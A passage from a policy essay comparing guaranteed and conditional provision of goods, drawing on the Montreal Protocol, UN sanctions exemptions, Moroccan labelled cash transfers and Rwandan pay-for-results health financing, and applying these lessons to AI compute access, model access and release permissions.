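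Barrett says that members never had to impose the restrictions, though the bans did take legal effect from 1990 onwards. They lost practical importance as nearly every country joined.

The Protocol also had unusual advantages. Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper than industry had predicted, the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell them, and the public was alarmed about the ozone hole. The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money. The fund was also less generous than it sounds. In 1997 the Indian organisation Development Alternatives estimated that compliance would cost India about $1.6 billion. The fund had approved some $24 million over four years, though India still had until 2010 to finish.

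Barrett doubts that broad trade restrictions would work as well for climate change. More severe threats are usually harder to believe, and countries that considered the demands unfair might retaliate. The Montreal restrictions covered a short list of chemicals and products closely tied to the harm.

### Who should lose when the partner refuses?

If South Korea had stayed out, much of the cost would have fallen on its electronics exporters, whose complaints a government would find hard to ignore. Patients had more protection, because members left medical aerosols off the list of banned products and allowed small amounts of CFCs for uses critical to human health.

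An asset freeze targets decision-makers more directly. When the UN Security Council freezes the assets of a militia's leaders, nobody may supply them with money or goods. But aid agencies often work in places that these groups control. Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) explains that for decades an agency risked legal liability if a sanctioned group diverted its aid or benefited incidentally from its work.

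The Council used to negotiate exemptions one crisis at a time. By October 2021 more than 22 million Afghans faced severe hunger, but the Council didn't approve an exemption for Afghanistan until December. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that negotiating exemptions after a crisis had begun wasted time in both Afghanistan and Somalia.

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which gives advance permission, under every UN asset freeze, for the money, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or other support for basic human needs. The exemption covers UN bodies, international organisations, charities that take part in UN relief plans, and their staff and partners. These providers must make reasonable efforts to keep listed people from benefiting, and the UN's relief coordinator reports every year on any diversion. Konstandakis reproduces the resolution in *UN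 Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*.

India abstained, fearing that terrorist groups would misuse the exemption, and the Council at first applied it to the sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida for only two years. In December 2024 it voted unanimously to remove that limit. According to Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), aid organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the exemption led to diversion. Some of them had an interest in keeping the exemption, and diversion is hard to see in a war zone, but the sanctions experts had less reason to overlook diversion. International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) found that agencies had also gained better access to banks.

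The resolution doesn't cover sanctions that countries impose on their own, but the United States, Britain and the European Union have added similar exemptions to theirs. An exemption helps only if intermediaries such as banks act on it. In June 2025, Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* reported that banks still often delayed transfers to regions affected by sanctions and sometimes refused them. A bank earns little from a charity's transfer and could face a large fine for a mistake. Bank regulators often know little about the exemptions and tolerate no risk, according to Norwegian Refugee Council's *NRC recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers*.

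### Can a label replace a condition?

A provider may be able to say what a good is for without punishing anyone who uses it differently. Morocco's education ministry tried this with cash for poor rural families. In *Turning a Shove into a Nudge*, Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015) measured the results over two years. They randomly assigned 318 school districts to a comparison group or to one of four versions of the programme. The payments were small, about 8 to 13 dollars a month per child.

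In the labelled versions, parents signed their children up with the headmaster, and flyers presented the programme as a fight against school dropout. Families kept the money even if a child stopped attending. In the conditional versions, a child who missed school more than four times in a month lost that month's payment. The ministry paid fathers in some districts and mothers in others.

| What families received | Attending school after two years | Dropped out, among pupils enrolled at the start | Attending again, among children who had already dropped out |
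|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| Labelled cash, paid to fathers | 81.1% | 2.4% | 26.8% |
| Labelled cash, paid to mothers | 81.5% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Conditional cash, paid to fathers | 79.2% | 3.8% | 21.0% |
| Conditional cash, paid to mothers | 79.0% | 2.8% | 22.4% |

These figures adjust for differences between the groups. The labelled cash worked at least as well as the conditional cash, and perhaps better for children who had already left school, though that difference could be due to chance. Parents in every version came to think more highly of education, apparently because they saw the programme as a sign that schooling was worthwhile. Dropping a condition also saves money. In Mexico's best-known cash programme, selecting households and checking conditions accounted for 60% of administrative costs.

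The experiment is weaker evidence against enforcement than the table suggests, because few parents knew about the condition. At the end of the second year, only about 15% of parents in the conditional districts thought the money depended on attendance, compared with 12% in the labelled ones. No group received cash without the label, so nobody can tell how much the label added to the effect of the money. More children stayed in school, but the labelled cash had no clear effect on their arithmetic. In Malawi, where the programme did stop paying girls who left school, the condition raised enrolment.

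A label probably works best when the recipient already shares the provider's aim. Most parents want their children to do well, so a reminder may be enough, but including safety guidance with a shipment of chips won't stop a government that wants to build a dangerous model.

### Can the provider pay for results?

Payment by results ties the condition to the good's purpose. In 2005 Rwanda adopted a national scheme that paid clinics for each of 14 services for mothers and children, on top of their usual funding. For example, a clinic earned $4.59 for each birth there, according to *The effect of performance-based financing on illness, care-seeking and treatment among children*.

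*Drivers of improved health sector performance in Rwanda* describes a trial of the scheme by Basinga and colleagues. A random half of the 166 health facilities they studied began receiving the payments in 2006, while the rest kept the traditional funding for almost two years. Births in the paid facilities rose by 23%, and the quality of care during pregnancy improved by 0.157 standard deviations, but the share of women who made at least four visits during pregnancy didn't change. The review *How can human resources for health interventions contribute to sexual, reproductive, maternal* notes that the effects were greatest for services that paid the most and took the least effort. A nurse can arrange one birth at the clinic more easily than she can persuade a woman to visit four times.

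Payment by results also can't fix problems that staff don't control. For example, a bonus for the nurse won't keep vaccines cold in a clinic without electricity. LSE's *Improving effective health coverage* (2022) reports that, according to World Bank researchers de Walque and Kandpal, about two-thirds of the causes of poor care in poorer countries are unrelated to how hard health workers try.

Unconditional money can help such a clinic. In a Nigerian trial, some districts received payment by results and others received money for their clinics without that condition. *Evidence on result-based financing in maternal and child health* reports that both approaches improved key services. *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery* (Sato and Belel, 2020) found that in one of the trial's three states, payment by results increased the number of most services more than unconditional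 money did. *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues) suggests that countries may need to move away from performance pay but keep sending money directly to clinics and letting them decide how to spend it.

### Who judges compliance, and how much notice should people get?

If the provider alone decides whether a partner has complied, it can change its mind whenever it wants something else. The Montreal Protocol's members share this power through a committee that approves projects for the protocol's fund, with seven seats for richer members and seven for poorer ones. If the committee can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither group can reward its friends on its own. However, the fund was slow to pay out in its early years.

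Members could also keep importing from a non-member if their joint meeting found that the country fully complied with the treaty's limits. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did about CFCs, not on whether it had signed. The members had a stake in the decision, since some of their companies competed with the non-member's companies. A court or technical agency would be more independent, but governments may be less willing to obey it.

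The treaty also gave people time to adjust. It set dates for the main bans in advance and allowed poorer members ten more years than richer ones to give up the chemicals. In the meantime, richer members could exceed their own production limits by up to 15% to supply the basic needs of poorer members. That kept refrigerators running without encouraging anyone to build new CFC factories.

The delay had drawbacks. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of the main chemicals almost doubled and India's almost tripled. By 1997, African governments were complaining about imports of used refrigerators that needed chemicals that would soon be unavailable. Smugglers also passed off newly made CFCs as recycled ones, which members could still trade.

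If people need a good every day, the notice given before it is withdrawn should be long enough to replace the supply. The termination clause in Zambia's draft health agreement did not allow that much time.

### What would these choices look like for AI?

An AI provider could guarantee access for uses that protect people and set conditions on uses that could endanger them. Someone would need to be able to check that both the guarantee and the conditions are being met.

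| Good | Guaranteed | Conditional on safety commitments | What someone must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running existing models for health care, cyber defence and safety tests | Clusters large enough to train a frontier model | How much compute each customer uses in total, and whether they are training a model |
| Access to models | Finding and repairing flaws, and testing by external evaluators | Tools for practising attacks | Who the users are, and whether they may test the systems they target |
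| Permission to release | Access for testers and defenders while officials review the model | Release to the public | Whether the model passed tests that the developer didn't control |

The Montreal example suggests that a threat to withhold large clusters could be believable. If some countries limit dangerous training runs, developers may move to countries that don't, as CFC factories might have done. Withholding large clusters from those countries would then protect the provider as well as put pressure on the countries, while withholding the compute they need to read X-rays would not protect anyone.

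That distinction is easier to write down than to enforce. A customer could combine many small allocations, each looking like a hospital's, into one large training run. To detect this, cloud companies would have to add up usage across accounts and probably across companies. They would also need to tell training from ordinary use without reading patients' records. Chips that a country owns are harder to monitor. Any limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve.

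Cloud companies might behave like the banks. If a company faces a large fine for serving the wrong customer and earns little from a clinic, it may turn the clinic away even though the rules exempt it. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing a clear list of exempt uses and protecting companies that follow it in good faith.

The recipient also needs to be able to check the provider's promise. A guarantee gives the hospital little protection if the provider can switch off its chips during a trade dispute. A contract could require two years' notice before a cutoff and let an outside body decide whether misuse has occurred, but a powerful government might ignore both terms. Storing open models on local computers would give the hospital a fallback that no supplier could withdraw.

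In June 2026, the export order led Anthropic to shut off Mythos even for vetted defenders. If officials and the company had already agreed on a list of defenders who would keep access during an emergency, those defenders might have been able to keep repairing software. The list would have had to be short and well guarded, because attackers would try to get onto it.

Payment by results could suit volunteers who repair open-source software, but a flat fee for each repair would probably produce many easy repairs and few hard ones, as in Rwanda. Payments would have to rise with the seriousness of the flaw, and someone other than the volunteer would have to judge how serious it was and confirm that the repair worked.

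No government appears to have tried guaranteeing a core supply of compute while making compute for large training runs conditional on safety. The 0.65 in the example is therefore a guess, and a small error in it would reverse the result. Too few countries buy large clusters for a proper experiment, but thousands of laboratories and small companies rent compute. A cloud provider could guarantee all of them a basic allowance, offer extra compute to a randomly chosen half in return for sharing their safety tests, and count how many accept.
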